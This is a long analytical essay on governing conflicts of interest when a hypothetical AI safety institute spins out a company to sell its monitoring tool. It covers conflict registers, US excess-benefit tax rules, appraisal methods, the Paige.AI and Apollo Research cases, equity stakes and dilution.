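Haarmann and colleagues describe how the University of Pittsburgh handled suspicions about its researcher Stephen Breuning. Robert Sprague, who worked with Breuning on a federal grant, told the National Institute of Mental Health that he suspected Breuning of falsifying research. The agency contacted the university, which held a few meetings and found no serious fault. The university had looked at Breuning's earlier research elsewhere but not at his work in Pittsburgh. Three years later, the agency found that Breuning had committed "serious scientific misconduct". It also criticised Sprague's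 oversight, and he lost his grant after 17 years of continuous funding.

Haarmann and colleagues present the case as a university protecting its reputation, although a careless inquiry could have ended the same way. The hypothetical institute would have a similar reason to avoid looking closely at its monitoring tool, because a serious fault would embarrass the people who built it, even if the institute had given the tool away.

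Career interests can distort judgement even when no company is paying. In another example from the same source, a physician with no financial ties to the subject held a leading role in a professional society and influenced which outcomes a systematic review would examine, so that the results matched the society's stated view. A tester who hopes to join the new company has a similar reason to please its founders.

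Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to record. A tester who worked with a founder for five years may give the tool the benefit of the doubt, while a tester the founders did not invite to join them may be too hard on it. The register needs to show only that the tester and the founder worked together and that someone else could do the review.

A non-financial interest can also become a financial one. An institute known for monitoring AI models might argue for rules that require monitoring. It may be right about the rules, but its monitoring company would gain customers if governments adopted them.

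The institute could reasonably list a non-financial interest only if it could affect a named decision and is strong enough that the institute would consider giving that decision to someone else. A tester's general belief that advanced AI is dangerous would not usually qualify. A register of every friendship and opinion would be intrusive, and few people would read it.

### How many institutions had a written policy

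Universities and hospitals offer fewer models for this work than one might expect, because many had no written policy on their own conflicts. Ehringhaus and colleagues surveyed the deans of US medical schools for a 2008 study, and the HHS Inspector General surveyed a random sample of NIH grantees for the 2011 report. Resnik and colleagues published figures for the 100 leading US research institutions in 2016, and both McCoy and colleagues and Haarmann and colleagues cite those figures. *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals* (Fabbri, Hone and colleagues, 2021) also includes a Canadian study by Rochon and colleagues.

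| Study | Institutions | Date of the data | What the researchers counted | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehringhaus and colleagues, 2008 | US medical schools | 2006 | Policies on the school's own financial interests, as deans reported them | 30 of 79 (38%) |
| Rochon and colleagues, 2010 | Canadian medical schools, teaching hospitals and their universities | 2005–06 | Policies on institutional conflicts, from websites and university officials | 41 of 74 (55%) |
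| HHS Inspector General, 2011 | NIH grantees of all kinds | Questions about fiscal year 2008 | Written policies on institutional conflicts, as grantees reported them | 69 of 156 (44%) |
| Resnik and colleagues, 2016 | The 100 leading US research institutions | 2014 | Publicly available policies on institutional conflicts | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The US figures of 38, 44 and then 28 percent do not form one trend, because the studies covered different groups of institutions and counted different things. Resnik and colleagues counted only public policies, so a university with an internal policy could count towards the 44 percent but not the 28 percent. Policies could therefore have become more common between 2008 and 2014 even though the percentage is lower.

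Missing answers add uncertainty. The Inspector General wrote to 250 grantees, and 94 did not reply. The share of the sample with a policy would be 28 percent if none of those 94 had one and 65 percent if they all did. KFF Health News' *38% of U.S. Medical Schools Have Policies To Prevent Conflicts of Interest* says that researchers approached 125 medical schools and 86 responded. Deans may also have overstated their progress, since they knew their own association had been urging them to adopt such policies.

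Medical schools were more likely to have policies on their officials' financial interests than on their own. About two thirds had policies covering trustees, and seven in ten had policies covering senior and midlevel officials. An institution that copied this pattern would ask its director about her shares but might never record the shares it owns.

Among the Inspector General's respondents, 15 of the 69 grantees with a written policy on institutional conflicts had identified at least one conflict, compared with 3 of the 87 without a policy. The most common conflict was a shareholding in a private company, which a spinout usually creates. These figures don't show whether policies helped institutions notice their conflicts or whether institutions with many company ties were more likely to write policies. There is also no direct evidence that policies improve research, since none of the 22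 studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed had measured their effect on it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH regulate institutional conflicts of interest, as it already did researchers' conflicts. The office's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees* lists the recommendation as closed on 3 April 2024 without being implemented. An institution that wants a register of conflicts will probably have to adopt one voluntarily.

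### Getting the information in time

A written policy does little good if the person who applies it hears about deals too late. This was the main concern of the 25 administrators McCoy and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2021. The researchers approached 43, mostly at institutions among the top 75 in the United States by research funding. When asked how their institutions could handle conflicts better, the administrators mentioned communication with the technology transfer office far more often than policies or committees. One said that other universities had stronger policies but that good communication filled some of the gaps.

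Poor communication came partly from tension between the conflict office and the technology transfer office. One administrator felt that most of the university saw the conflict office as a "rate limiting step". Another described a technology transfer office that had hired people from the corporate world to push innovation, and then "nobody was communicating". That institution later went back to hiring people with more of an academic focus.

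Several administrators said relations had improved over time. One had invited technology transfer staff to sit in on discussions of conflicts so they could hear the reviewers' concerns. Others relied on a senior research official to bring the offices together.

At a small AI safety institute, the director may both negotiate the deal and be responsible for policing conflicts, with no second office to object. The hypothetical institute should therefore give the register of conflicts to someone else, such as its head of finance, who would report to the trustees on this work.

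The administrators wanted to receive information early, under a formal rule and, if possible, automatically. Without such a rule, even helpful colleagues leave things out. One administrator said, "I don't know what information I'm not getting". At one institution, the conflict office ran a monthly report from a shared database to catch any licence that someone had forgotten to mention. At another, the office depended on a quarterly list and could miss a company if the list was late or incomplete.

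In 2008, two associations of universities and medical schools published a model policy that asks technology transfer offices to report at least quarterly. McCoy and colleagues think this may be too slow for institutions with many deals. It could also be too slow for an institute with only one, since the founders might go from first talks to a signed licence within three months. Such an institute could do without a database and require that nobody sign an agreement with the company, or with a developer that might buy from it, until the keeper of the register has a copy.

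The interviews are better evidence of what conflict officers find difficult than of what reduces bias. McCoy and colleagues did not interview technology transfer staff, who might have described the same delays differently. The administrators also judged the success of their own programmes, and those who get on well with their colleagues may rate a programme more highly even if it catches no more conflicts.

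### Approval before signing or notice afterwards

Some of the institutions interviewed required the conflict office or a committee to approve a licence before anyone signed it. At one, the committee had to approve every new company that would license the university's technology. It learned which staff were involved, what positions they might take, and whether they or the university would receive shares. Such committees did not usually advise on business terms. Some administrators elsewhere were content to hear about a licence around the time of signing, and some thought prior approval unnecessary for typical deals because the agreements rarely varied.

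The case for notice is strongest at a university that signs many licences. The largest research institutions signed an average of 83 licences and options each in 2020, according to survey figures that McCoy and colleagues cite. A committee that had to approve all of them could delay routine deals and might stop reading them carefully.

An institute forming its first company has one agreement to review and no standard version to compare it with. Requiring approval in advance adds little work. If the committee hears about the deal only afterwards, it may have to ask the founders to give up something they have already been promised, and the company's lawyers may refuse. Staff may treat approval as proof that the conflicts are gone, so the committee should approve the deal together with the register to keep the remaining conflicts on record.

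No study has compared the results of the two methods, so the choice depends on these practical arguments. They favour prior approval for any agreement that creates a company, gives someone shares or puts a person on both sides. Notice is enough for later licences on the same terms if none of the events in the register's last column has occurred.

At the invented institute, the committee could consist of two trustees with no stake in the company and one outside member. Haarmann and colleagues note that existing guidance for medical institutions also recommends including outside members where possible. The committee should first review the register before negotiations begin, because someone without an interest in the company has to bargain with the founders over the price of the tool. It should review the register again just before signing, to check that the final terms match the entries.

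## Pricing what the company takes with it

Once the committee has reviewed the register of conflicts, someone has to set a price for what the company will take. A charity can lose more at this point than at any other, because one agreement may transfer its code, data, name and best staff to the company. After signing, the charity can no longer refuse to sell and has only the rights the contract gives it. A low price is also hard to correct once investors have bought shares based on the deal.

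The usual pressure to get a good price is also weak. Trustees who sell a charity's assets too cheaply don't lose their own money, as a business owner would, and donors cannot ask for a refund. The people who best understand the technology may be the ones buying it.

### What US law forbids

US charities are exempt from tax on condition that they serve the public. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes two bans that enforce this condition, one on private inurement and one on private benefit. Inurement means that a charity's assets enrich its insiders, while private benefit can go to anyone. The two overlap heavily in practice, and breaking either ban is grounds for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to revoke the charity's exemption. Selling an asset too cheaply to an outsider can therefore also put the exemption at risk. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness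 Procedures* makes the same point about charities that overpay outsiders.

Revoking a charity's tax exemption hurts the charity, which has already lost money on the deal. In 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the Internal Revenue Code to penalize the people who gain. Under the US Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018), an insider who receives something from a charity worth more than they give in return owes tax on the difference, called the excess benefit. The IRS can still propose revocation too, according to its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*.

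The statute's term for an insider is "disqualified person". It covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal, their close relatives, and any company in which these people hold more than 35 percent of the votes. A director who resigns a year before buying the charity's software is still an insider. Private foundations fall outside section 4958 and face separate, stricter rules on deals with their insiders.

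The hypothetical institute is a public charity, so section 4958 applies to it. Suppose an appraiser values the monitoring tool at $3 million, and the new company pays $1 million for it. The two founders and the trustee who invests together hold 70 percent of the company's votes. If all three had substantial influence at the institute, the company is also an insider and has received an excess benefit of $2 million.

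| Payment | Calculation | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tax on insiders | 25% of $2 million | $500,000 | The government |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of $2 million is $200,000, but the cap applies | $20,000 | The government |
| Repayment of the excess benefit | The full excess, at least | $2 million | The institute |
| Further tax on insiders who do not repay in time | 200% of $2 million | $4 million | The government |

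Insiders who repay in time would pay at least $2.5 million in all, and those who do not would owe $4.5 million in tax. The repayment deadline is the date the IRS mails a formal notice of the initial tax or the date it assesses the tax, whichever comes first. If several people are liable for a tax, the IRS can collect the whole sum from any of them.

The insiders must generally repay in cash, and a written promise to pay later does not count. If the institute agrees, they can return the tool instead. They then get credit for its value on the day of the deal or the day of its return, whichever is lower, so they bear any fall in value.

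The penalty for approving a bad deal is much lighter. It applies to officers, directors and trustees who knew that the deal gave an insider too much, unless their part in it was not wilful and had a reasonable cause. The penalty is capped at $20,000 for the whole deal, however many people approved it. Trustees who knowingly gave away $2 million would together owe $20,000, or 1 percent of what the institute lost. Their other legal duties and the risk to the institute's exemption give them stronger reasons to be careful.

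The example also depends on who counts as an insider. A trustee clearly does, but whether a senior researcher does depends on how much influence they have in fact. If neither founder had substantial influence and the trustee held only 10 percent of the votes, the company would not itself be an insider. The IRS could still ask whether the trustee had benefited indirectly, and the ban on private benefit would still apply.

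### How a charity earns a presumption of fairness

A charity can protect itself by following a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). If people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, rely on suitable data about the price, and record their reasons at the time, the IRS must presume that the price is fair. The IRS can overturn this presumption only with enough evidence to outweigh the data the charity used.

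Everyone who approves the deal has to pass five tests. They cannot be an insider who takes part in the deal or gains from it, or a relative of one. They cannot work under such an insider or receive pay that the insider approves. They cannot have a material financial interest that the deal affects. They also cannot trade favours with an insider by approving each other's deals. Someone who fails a test may answer the committee's questions but must leave before the debate and the vote.

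At the invented institute, the trustee who wants to invest plainly fails the tests. The director has no money in the company, but she probably fails too, because the trustees set her pay and one of them is a buyer. A trustee who is an old friend of the founders would pass, because the tests cover only money, jobs, family and exchanged favours. The institute's register of conflicts also lists friendship and reputation, so the committee should use both the tests and the register.

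The institute's committee has two trustees and one outside member, which the regulation permits if state law does. The institute should check its state's law before the vote. If the law requires a committee of trustees, the outsider can advise while the two trustees decide.

For a sale of property, the regulation gives two examples of suitable data: a current independent appraisal of everything the charity will transfer, and offers from open, competitive bidding. The data must also fit the case. In one of the regulation's examples, a university sets its president's pay using a national survey in which the highest salary is seven times the lowest. That survey is not suitable because it does not separate large universities from small ones, but a survey of pay at similar universities in the same region would be. By the same reasoning, general business software prices would be of little use to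 the institute in pricing a tool that monitors AI models.

Charities with annual receipts below $1 million may rely on pay figures from three similar organisations when they set salaries. The regulation has no similar exception for property, so a very small institute that sells its software needs data that meets the same standard as a large hospital's.

The committee must write its record within 60 days of the final decision or before its next meeting, whichever is later. The record has to include:

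- the terms of the deal and the date of approval
- who was present for the debate and who voted
- the data on price and how the committee obtained it
- what any member with a conflict did
- the reasons for any price outside the range in the data.

This procedure also protects the parties from hindsight. If the contract fixes the price, the IRS can generally use only facts that existed on the day of signing. If the founders sold the company for $100 million three years later, the sale would not show that $3 million had been too low.

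Skipping the procedure does not make a deal unlawful, and under the regulation nobody should infer an excess benefit from the omission. Nonprofit Law Blog adds that the steps may be too burdensome for a small charity when the terms obviously favour it. With new technology that is seldom obvious, and an appraisal is cheap compared with a $500,000 tax. But trustees who qualify for the presumption still have their duties under state law, and even a careful committee can rely on an appraisal that is wrong.

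### The Paige.AI deal

Memorial Sloan Kettering's licence to Paige.AI shows what can happen when a charity has no outside evidence of the price. ProPublica, which investigated the deal with *The New York Times*, reported that the company launched in February 2018 with $25 million of venture capital and exclusive rights to use the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides and 60 years of its pathologists' work on them. The licence ran for eight years, according to the New York State Science and Technology Law Center's *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions*. In return, the hospital received about 9 percent of the company.

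All three founders were hospital insiders who held shares in the company. David Klimstra chaired the pathology department, Thomas Fuchs ran a laboratory there, and Norman Selby sat on the executive committee of the hospital's board. Three more board members, Stanley Druckenmiller, Alexander Robertson and Marie-Josée Kravis, invested in the company.

The hospital did not seek an independent valuation of the archive or invite competing bids. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, told ProPublica that it relied on some of the investors to set a value, with guidance from hedge fund leaders on the board. Investors in the buyer gain from a low price, so their valuation was weak evidence of what the slides were worth. Beattie said that a law firm, which he did not name, had judged it a good deal. Nell Minow, who has written books on corporate governance, called the process "inadequate".

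Beattie argued that the hospital had little choice. "We were desperate," he said, and "we couldn't find investors." Officials said that board members put money in only after early attempts to interest outsiders had failed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said in a statement that independent board members and managers had vetted the deal. Everyone with an interest in the company had a management plan that kept them out of the hospital's decisions about it. The pathology department would receive research funds under the licence, and any income from the hospital's shares would go back into research.

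A shortage of buyers can justify a low price, and written refusals from ten investors would have been useful evidence of a shortage. But the hospital had sought investors for one company founded by its own insiders, which did not test whether others would license the slides. Klimstra told colleagues that Google had twice asked for access and that the hospital had turned it down, while Beattie said there had never been serious talks. Open bidding would have shown whether another company would pay more.

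The board may have met the federal procedure's requirement for approval if the members with a stake stayed out of the decision, as the hospital said. Its data on price looks weaker, because some of it came from the buyer's side. Without an appraisal or bids, the hospital could not show that 9 percent was enough. But federal law does not strictly require either, as ProPublica noted, and their absence does not prove that 9 percent was too little or that the deal was unlawful.

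The hospital also lost goodwill among its own staff over the deal. Some pathologists learned of it online after the announcement and objected that the founders had received shares in a company built on their colleagues' work. Others questioned the use of patients' data for profit, although the hospital removed identifying details from the images it shared. After reporters began asking questions, Klimstra said he would give up his shares, and the hospital later barred board members from investing in its new spinouts.

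### What the hospital's shares became

Paige.AI did well for several years. It won approval for its software in Europe and the United States and had raised more than $220 million by 2021, according to MedTech Dive. Investors from outside the hospital eventually came in, including Goldman Sachs, which has invested $30 million since 2020, according to its *Helping AI Conquer Cancer*.

In August 2025 the health technology company Tempus bought Paige.AI, mostly with its own stock. The companies announced a price of $81.25 million, less than 40 percent of the money Paige.AI was known to have raised. In its quarterly report, Tempus valued the payment at $102.7 million, using its share price on the day the sale closed. Tempus also took on $39.5 million of cloud computing commitments that Paige.AI did not expect to use.

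Tempus's report does not break the payment down by shareholder, so the hospital's proceeds are not public. If the hospital had still owned 9 percent and every share had been paid the same amount, it would have received about $9 million. The real figure may be much lower. Later investment rounds normally dilute earlier owners, shrinking their percentage of the company. Venture investors also often have the right to recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything, which can leave ordinary shareholders with nothing when a company sells for less than half of what it raised.

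The result supports Beattie's claim that the venture was risky, but it does not settle whether the hospital got a fair price in 2018, because that depends on what people could have known then. The slides kept some of their value. Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* reports that the data helped attract Tempus, and that Paige.AI had licensed nearly 7 million digitised slides from the hospital. A hospital that took part of its payment in cash would keep that cash whatever happened to the company.

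### Apollo Research's purchase of its own work

Apollo Research got the outside valuation that Memorial Sloan Kettering had skipped. It had worked under a fiscal sponsor, and in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) reports that it hired "a leading external IP valuation firm" to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer. The new company then bought the property from the nonprofit at that value.

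This is a better process than asking investors for a figure, but outsiders cannot check the result. The announcement leaves out the price, the firm's name and its method. It does not list what the company bought, so a reader cannot tell whether the price covered the Apollo name as well as code and data. It also does not say who approved the sale for the nonprofit, or whether anyone else had a chance to bid.

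It also matters who instructed the appraiser. Apollo's announcement uses "we" both for those who hired the appraiser and for those who bought the property. If the same leaders did both, the buyers wrote the appraiser's brief. The fiscal sponsor may have checked the valuation closely on the seller's behalf, but the announcement does not mention this.

Apollo could answer most of these doubts by publishing the price, a summary of the method used to set it and the names of those who approved the sale. A company may have commercial reasons to keep a valuation private, especially while it is raising money. But Apollo's first investment round drew more offers than it could accept, so the nonprofit's donors have reason to ask how the sale price compares with the company's valuation in that round. Investors were also buying the team and its plans, so their interest does not show that the sale price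 was low.

### How an appraiser reaches a figure

An appraisal of new software depends mainly on a forecast. In one common method, relief from royalty, the appraiser estimates what a company would have to pay to license the technology if it did not own it, and then works out what those payments are worth today. Tempus used this method to value the software and other technology of Ambry Genetics, which it bought earlier in 2025. It listed its main assumptions as future revenue and expenses, the royalty rate, the discount rate and how quickly the technology would become obsolete.

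The hypothetical institute's appraiser might assume that the monitoring tool will sell for five years and that a fair royalty is 10 percent of sales. Because the sales are uncertain and in the future, the appraiser discounts them at a rate of 25 percent a year, so $1 due in a year is worth 80 cents now.

| Year | Forecast sales | Royalty at 10% | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $0.2 million | $0.16 million |
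| 2 | $6 million | $0.6 million | $0.38 million |
| 3 | $14 million | $1.4 million | $0.72 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $2.0 million | $0.82 million |
| 5 | $28 million | $2.8 million | $0.92 million |
| Total | $70 million | $7.0 million | $3.0 million |

The price depends heavily on the assumptions. Under the same forecast, the tool is worth about $4.1 million at a discount rate of 15 percent and $2 million at 40 percent. If the appraiser halves the sales forecast, the original $3 million valuation falls to $1.5 million. All of these assumptions could be defensible for a product that nobody has sold yet.

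The founders will probably supply the sales forecast, because nobody else knows the product as well. They gain if the appraiser sees a more cautious forecast than investors do. The institute should therefore hire the appraiser itself and ask the founders for every forecast they have shown investors. It should also ask the appraiser for a range of values. If the range is $2 million to $4.1 million, the committee can record why it chose $3 million.

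Bids are a useful check on the forecast because bidders risk their own money. A tool that only its inventors can maintain may attract no bids. Even so, offering it to five monitoring companies for a month would cost the institute little, and any refusals would belong in the committee's record.

### Cash, shares, royalties or a shared licence

The company does not have to pay the whole $3 million in cash. Section 4958 compares the total value on each side, so a company that pays $1 million in cash and $2 million in shares has paid the full price if the shares are really worth that much. The table shows how each form of payment might reach $3 million on its own.

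| Form of payment | How it could be worth $3 million | Main risk to the institute | Interest that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $3 million at signing | The company succeeds and the institute gains nothing more | None after payment |
| Shares | 15% of a company worth $20 million | The shares lose value, or other investors get paid first | The company's value as a whole |
| Royalty | 10% of sales for five years, on the forecast above | Sales fall short, or the company under-reports them | Sales of the tool |
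| Non-exclusive licences | $600,000 from each of five companies | Fewer than five companies want one | Renewals, if the licences have to be renewed |

Cash is the easiest payment to value and creates the smallest conflict of interest for the institute's testers. But a new company may not have $3 million, and its investors would rather spend their money on engineers. The institute could accept instalments, but it would then depend on the company's survival until the last one arrived.

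Shares are the hardest payment to value. Investors may price a company at $20 million based on shares that carry special rights, but the institute's ordinary shares would be worth less than 15 percent of that. The appraiser therefore has to value the shares as well as the tool. If the committee values the institute's shares at the investors' price, it may accept too few and unknowingly give the insiders an excess benefit.

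A royalty partly corrects a bad forecast. If the tool sells twice as well as the appraiser expected, the institute receives twice as much. A royalty is therefore attractive when the institute and the founders disagree about future sales. However, the institute needs a right to inspect the company's accounts, and the institute's income still depends on a product it may have to criticise.

A non-exclusive licence lets the institute license the same technology to others. This suits a safety institute because more developers can use a tool that detects dangerous behaviour, and no single licensee controls it. It can also limit favouritism if every licensee gets the same terms. The hospital's *Non-Negotiable Non-Exclusive Industry License Agreement for MSK Cell Lines* (2025) is a standard contract of this kind, so an insider has little to bargain over.

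The founders' company would pay less for a licence that its rivals could also buy, and some investors would refuse to back the company. Exclusive rights can make sense when a product needs years of costly development, as Paige.AI's did. An institute can often limit them to one use or a few years, and it can take them back if the company stops developing the product. Each of these limits lowers the price, so the appraiser needs to know the terms before valuing the tool.

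### What the appraisal leaves out

An appraisal of software and patents does not normally cover the people who wrote them, who may be most of what a buyer wants. When Tempus bought Paige.AI, it recorded $142.4 million of the price as goodwill because it could not assign that amount to particular assets and debts. Tempus attributed the goodwill mainly to Paige.AI's workforce and the expected growth of its own dataset. It did not value Paige.AI's software separately in its preliminary accounts.

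An institute can sell a tool too cheaply even with an honest appraisal. An appraiser who values the tool without its engineers may choose a low figure, because code that nobody understands is worth little. If the engineers then join the company, it receives a working product for the price of the code alone. The committee should tell the appraiser which staff are expected to move.

The institute can charge the company for the costs of losing staff, but not for the staff themselves, because it does not own them. If eight of its 40 employees leave and it costs $100,000 to hire and train each replacement, the institute loses $800,000 that does not appear in the appraisal. It might ask the company to cover part of this, or to hire people gradually so that safety tests already under way do not stop.

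Reputation is harder to price. A new company that can use a respected safety institute's name will find customers sooner, but if its product fails, the institute will take some of the blame. Memorial Sloan Kettering had planned a fundraising campaign called "Harnessing Big Data" in 2018 but abruptly changed the theme during the controversy over Paige.AI and hospital leaders' outside interests, according to KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign*. An institute can keep its name out of the sale and license it separately for a year or two, with a right to withdraw it.

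The price does not reflect what donors contributed, because an appraiser estimates future income and ignores past spending. Suppose donors gave the institute $5 million for the research behind the tool, and much of it went on methods that failed. The company benefits from knowing what does not work. A price of $3 million may still be the fair market value, but donors who expected the results to be free for everyone could reasonably feel that they had subsidised the founders.

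The institute should read its grant agreements before it offers exclusive rights, since some may require it to publish the work. It should also tell donors early that it may create a company, so that they can attach conditions to a grant or decline to make one. Apollo says it had discussed a possible conversion publicly since 2023 and had been open about it with the foundations that funded it.

An institute can protect some of the public value by keeping a permanent, free right to use the tool in its own research and to publish the methods behind it. The company may ask for a lower price in return. The trustees can accept a lower price if the appraiser's valuation accounts for that right, because the company is buying less.

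## Choosing and managing the ownership stake

An institution that accepts shares as payment becomes an investor in a business it may later have to criticise. If the hypothetical institute takes shares for its $3 million monitoring tool, in five years those shares might be worth more than its yearly budget. The trustees have to decide how much of the company to own, whether the shares should carry votes, and who will decide when to sell.

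### Four sizes of stake

| Stake | Income | Influence over the company | Pressure on the institution's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A fixed payment or royalties | Only what the contract gives | Little after a fixed payment; royalties still depend on sales |
| Small and passive, such as 10% | Usually nothing until the shares are sold, then possibly a lot | An ordinary shareholder's vote | Depends on what the shares are worth relative to the budget |
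| Large, such as 35% | A bigger part of any gain | Often a seat on the board and the power to block some major decisions | Strong, because the company's success is also the institution's |
| Control | Depends on the percentage owned, which can be under half | Can replace the directors and so stop a product | Strongest, because the institution is also responsible for the company |

A passive owner appoints no directors and gives the company no advice. This role suits an institute that mainly wants a fair return on its technology. A large stake without control is harder to justify for an institute that tests AI models. The institute would lose a lot of money if the company failed, but the other shareholders could still outvote it on whether to release a dangerous product.

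The percentage an institute can fairly receive for its technology depends on what the company is worth. A $3 million tool is a fair exchange for 10 percent of a company worth $30 million, including the tool. Asking for 40 percent in exchange for the same tool would imply that the whole company was worth only $7.5 million. An institute that wants a larger stake than its technology justifies has to pay for the difference.

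### Money and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's money and a vote on its decisions, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. This matters because the claim on money creates the financial conflict, and the vote is what gives the owner influence.

The University of Pennsylvania took away James Wilson's votes in Genovo but left him with a large financial interest in the trial's result, which was the opposite of what its purposes required.

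An owner can also hold a larger share of the votes than of the equity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has about 26 percent of OpenAI's equity but controls the company through special shares. UL, the American safety-testing organisation, uses a simpler method. According to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025*, a UL nonprofit owned 61.6 percent of the testing company's stock at the end of that year but had 94.1 percent of the votes, because its shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one.

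The invented institute could go further and take all of its $3 million in cash, plus one special share with no claim on profits. That share might let it veto a few named decisions, such as removing the feature that alerts users when the monitoring tool fails. Investors would probably accept a narrow veto more readily than a general one. The institute would have no money at stake, but its reputation still would be. If it had approved a change to the tool, its testers might find it awkward to report that the change was a mistake.

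### How large stakes affect venture funding

Founders often complain that universities take too much of their companies. Nando de Freitas, an AI researcher at Oxford, founded a company in 2014 to commercialise his work on neural networks, but gave it up over the university's demands and joined DeepMind. He asked, "why would I surrender half of my venture at its inception?" *The Burden of University Stakes for Spin-Outs* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2025), the best available study of this complaint, describes his case.

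The study covers 649 companies spun out of UK universities between 2010 and 2021, using the shareholder lists that British companies must publish. On average, universities held 31 percent of the shares that no one had paid for, and founding teams held the rest. By October 2024, 42 percent of the companies had raised venture capital.

Among companies where the university took more than the median stake, 46 percent raised venture capital, compared with 39 percent of the others. This is only weak evidence that large stakes do no harm, because universities may bargain hardest over their most promising companies, which would find investors more easily anyway.

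To get around this, Hellmann and colleagues used each university's average stake in its spinouts over the previous 12 months, limited to the same field of technology where possible. Suppose two equally promising software companies leave the same university in different years. The university had been taking 40 percent of similar companies before the first one left, but only 25 percent before the second. The second company's founders can point to the recent deals and ask for the same terms. Those deals involved other companies, so they should affect the new company's chances with investors only through the stake the university takes. Economists call a measure of this kind an instrument.

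Using the instrument reversed the result. Reducing the institution's stake by 10 percentage points raised the chance of getting venture capital in a given year by 8 to 10 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to founders having less reason to raise money for a company when they own less of it.

Policy changes at three universities gave similar results. In 2017 Imperial College London let founders keep up to 95 percent of the founding shares, and its average stake fell from 40 to 19 percent. Cambridge and Oxford reduced their stakes in 2019. Companies from all three universities became more likely to raise venture capital. But Imperial also brought its technology transfer work back in-house at about the same time, so a change in the quality of support for founders could account for some of the change there.

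The main method has a similar weakness. A university that becomes more generous with shares may also become better at introducing founders to investors, in which case the earlier deals would affect funding by a second route. The result held when the analysis allowed for year-to-year changes within each university, but the instrument was then weaker. The public records also omit licence terms, so a university with a small stake may have charged more in royalties. Two other British studies, which relied on correlations, found little evidence that large stakes deter investors.

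The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *How does Equity Allocation in University Spinouts affect Fundraising Success?* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2023), an earlier draft, estimated that a 10 percent larger stake lowered the probability of raising venture capital by only 3 percent on average. It found the effect mainly in less science-intensive firms, including those in AI and IT, and found no significant effect in engineering and biomedicine. Software founders may need less of a university's laboratory space and equipment, and so have less reason to accept a large stake. The 2025 version instead divided the sample by the stake each university took in its first year in the data, and found the harm concentrated among universities that started above 28.4 percent.

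A 10 percent stake in the hypothetical company is well below that level and closer to US practice, where universities usually take single-digit stakes. The study therefore gives the trustees little reason to fear that 10 percent would put investors off. It would give them reason to hesitate over 35 percent, especially for a software company. But the study measured fundraising, and a safety institute might reasonably accept slower growth in return for control over a dangerous product.

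### Dilution and the pressure calculation

The hypothetical institute accepts 1 million of the company's 10 million shares in exchange for its tool. At $3 a share, its stake is worth $3 million. For simplicity, this assumes that all shares carry the same rights, so the price investors pay also applies to the institute's shares.

The company then raises $10 million in a seed round, its first sale of shares to outside investors. It issues about 3.33 million new shares at $3 each. The institute still has 1 million shares, but the total is now 13.33 million, so dilution cuts its stake from 10 to 7.5 percent. The stake is worth the same as before because the company now has $10 million more in the bank.

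Later the company sells new shares that make up 20 percent of the total after the sale. Each existing owner's stake shrinks to 80 percent of its previous size, so the institute's stake falls from 7.5 percent to 6 percent. The investors in this round value the company at $200 million, including the money they invest, so the institute's shares are worth $12 million.

The trustees can estimate the pressure on the institute's judgement by asking how much a plausible change in the company's value would matter to it:

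pressure = (institute's percentage × change in the company's value) ÷ institute's yearly budget

After the later round, a 10 percent change in the company's value is $20 million. Six percent of that is $1.2 million, or 15 percent of the institute's $8 million budget.

| Stage | Institute's percentage | Value of the company | Value of the institute's shares | Effect of a 10% change | Part of yearly budget |
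|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $300,000 | 3.75% |
| After the seed round | 7.5% | $40 million | $3 million | $300,000 | 3.75% |
| After the later round | 6% | $200 million | $12 million | $1.2 million | 15% |

The institute's percentage stake fell by two fifths while the pressure quadrupled. That increase would go unnoticed under a policy that treats any holding under 10 percent as harmless, or in a conflict register that lists only percentages. AI developers pay the institute $2 million a year for tests. If four developers each paid a quarter of that, losing one would cost the institute $500,000, less than half of what it would lose from a 10 percent fall in the company's value.

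The 10 percent figure is arbitrary. Most test reports would not change the company's value, but a report that the tool misses half of all attacks might halve it, which would cost the institute $6 million. A damaging report on a rival's tool could raise the value of the institute's shares, so the institute should make the same calculation before it tests competitors' tools.

The calculation measures how much the institute could gain or lose, not how much this will bias its reports. The bias depends largely on how the institute plans to use the money. If the trustees expect to sell the shares next year and hire staff with the proceeds, a $1.2 million loss means fewer staff. If they treat the shares as an endowment and spend 5 percent of the value each year, the same loss cuts yearly spending by only $60,000, less than 1 percent of the budget. An institute can therefore reduce the pressure on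 its reports before it sells any shares by leaving the expected gains out of its plans.

The trustees could also set a limit in advance. If they decide that a 10 percent change in the value of the shares must not exceed the conflict register's threshold of $400,000, or 5 percent of the budget, the institute can hold shares worth up to $4 million. Its $12 million stake is three times that limit, so it should sell two thirds of its shares when it can.

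For a passive owner, accepting dilution is usually better than buying new shares in each round to protect its percentage. To stay at 10 percent, the institute would have to invest $1 million in the seed round and $4 million in the later one. That would use more than half of a year's budget, including money that donors gave for safety research. It would also raise the pressure to 25 percent of the budget.

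### Managing the shares at arm's length

An institute that keeps shares needs to guard against changing its research to benefit its investment and against using what it learns from research to trade the shares. Separating the people who manage the shares from those who run the tests helps prevent both abuses.

The institute should have its shares managed by someone who has no part in testing and no stake in the company. A large institution can hire an investment firm. For a single holding of $3 million, a trustee without a conflict and an outside adviser may be enough if they work from written instructions. The instructions should also cover voting. An institute that wants to be a passive owner might tell the manager to abstain except on proposals that would change the rights attached to its own shares.

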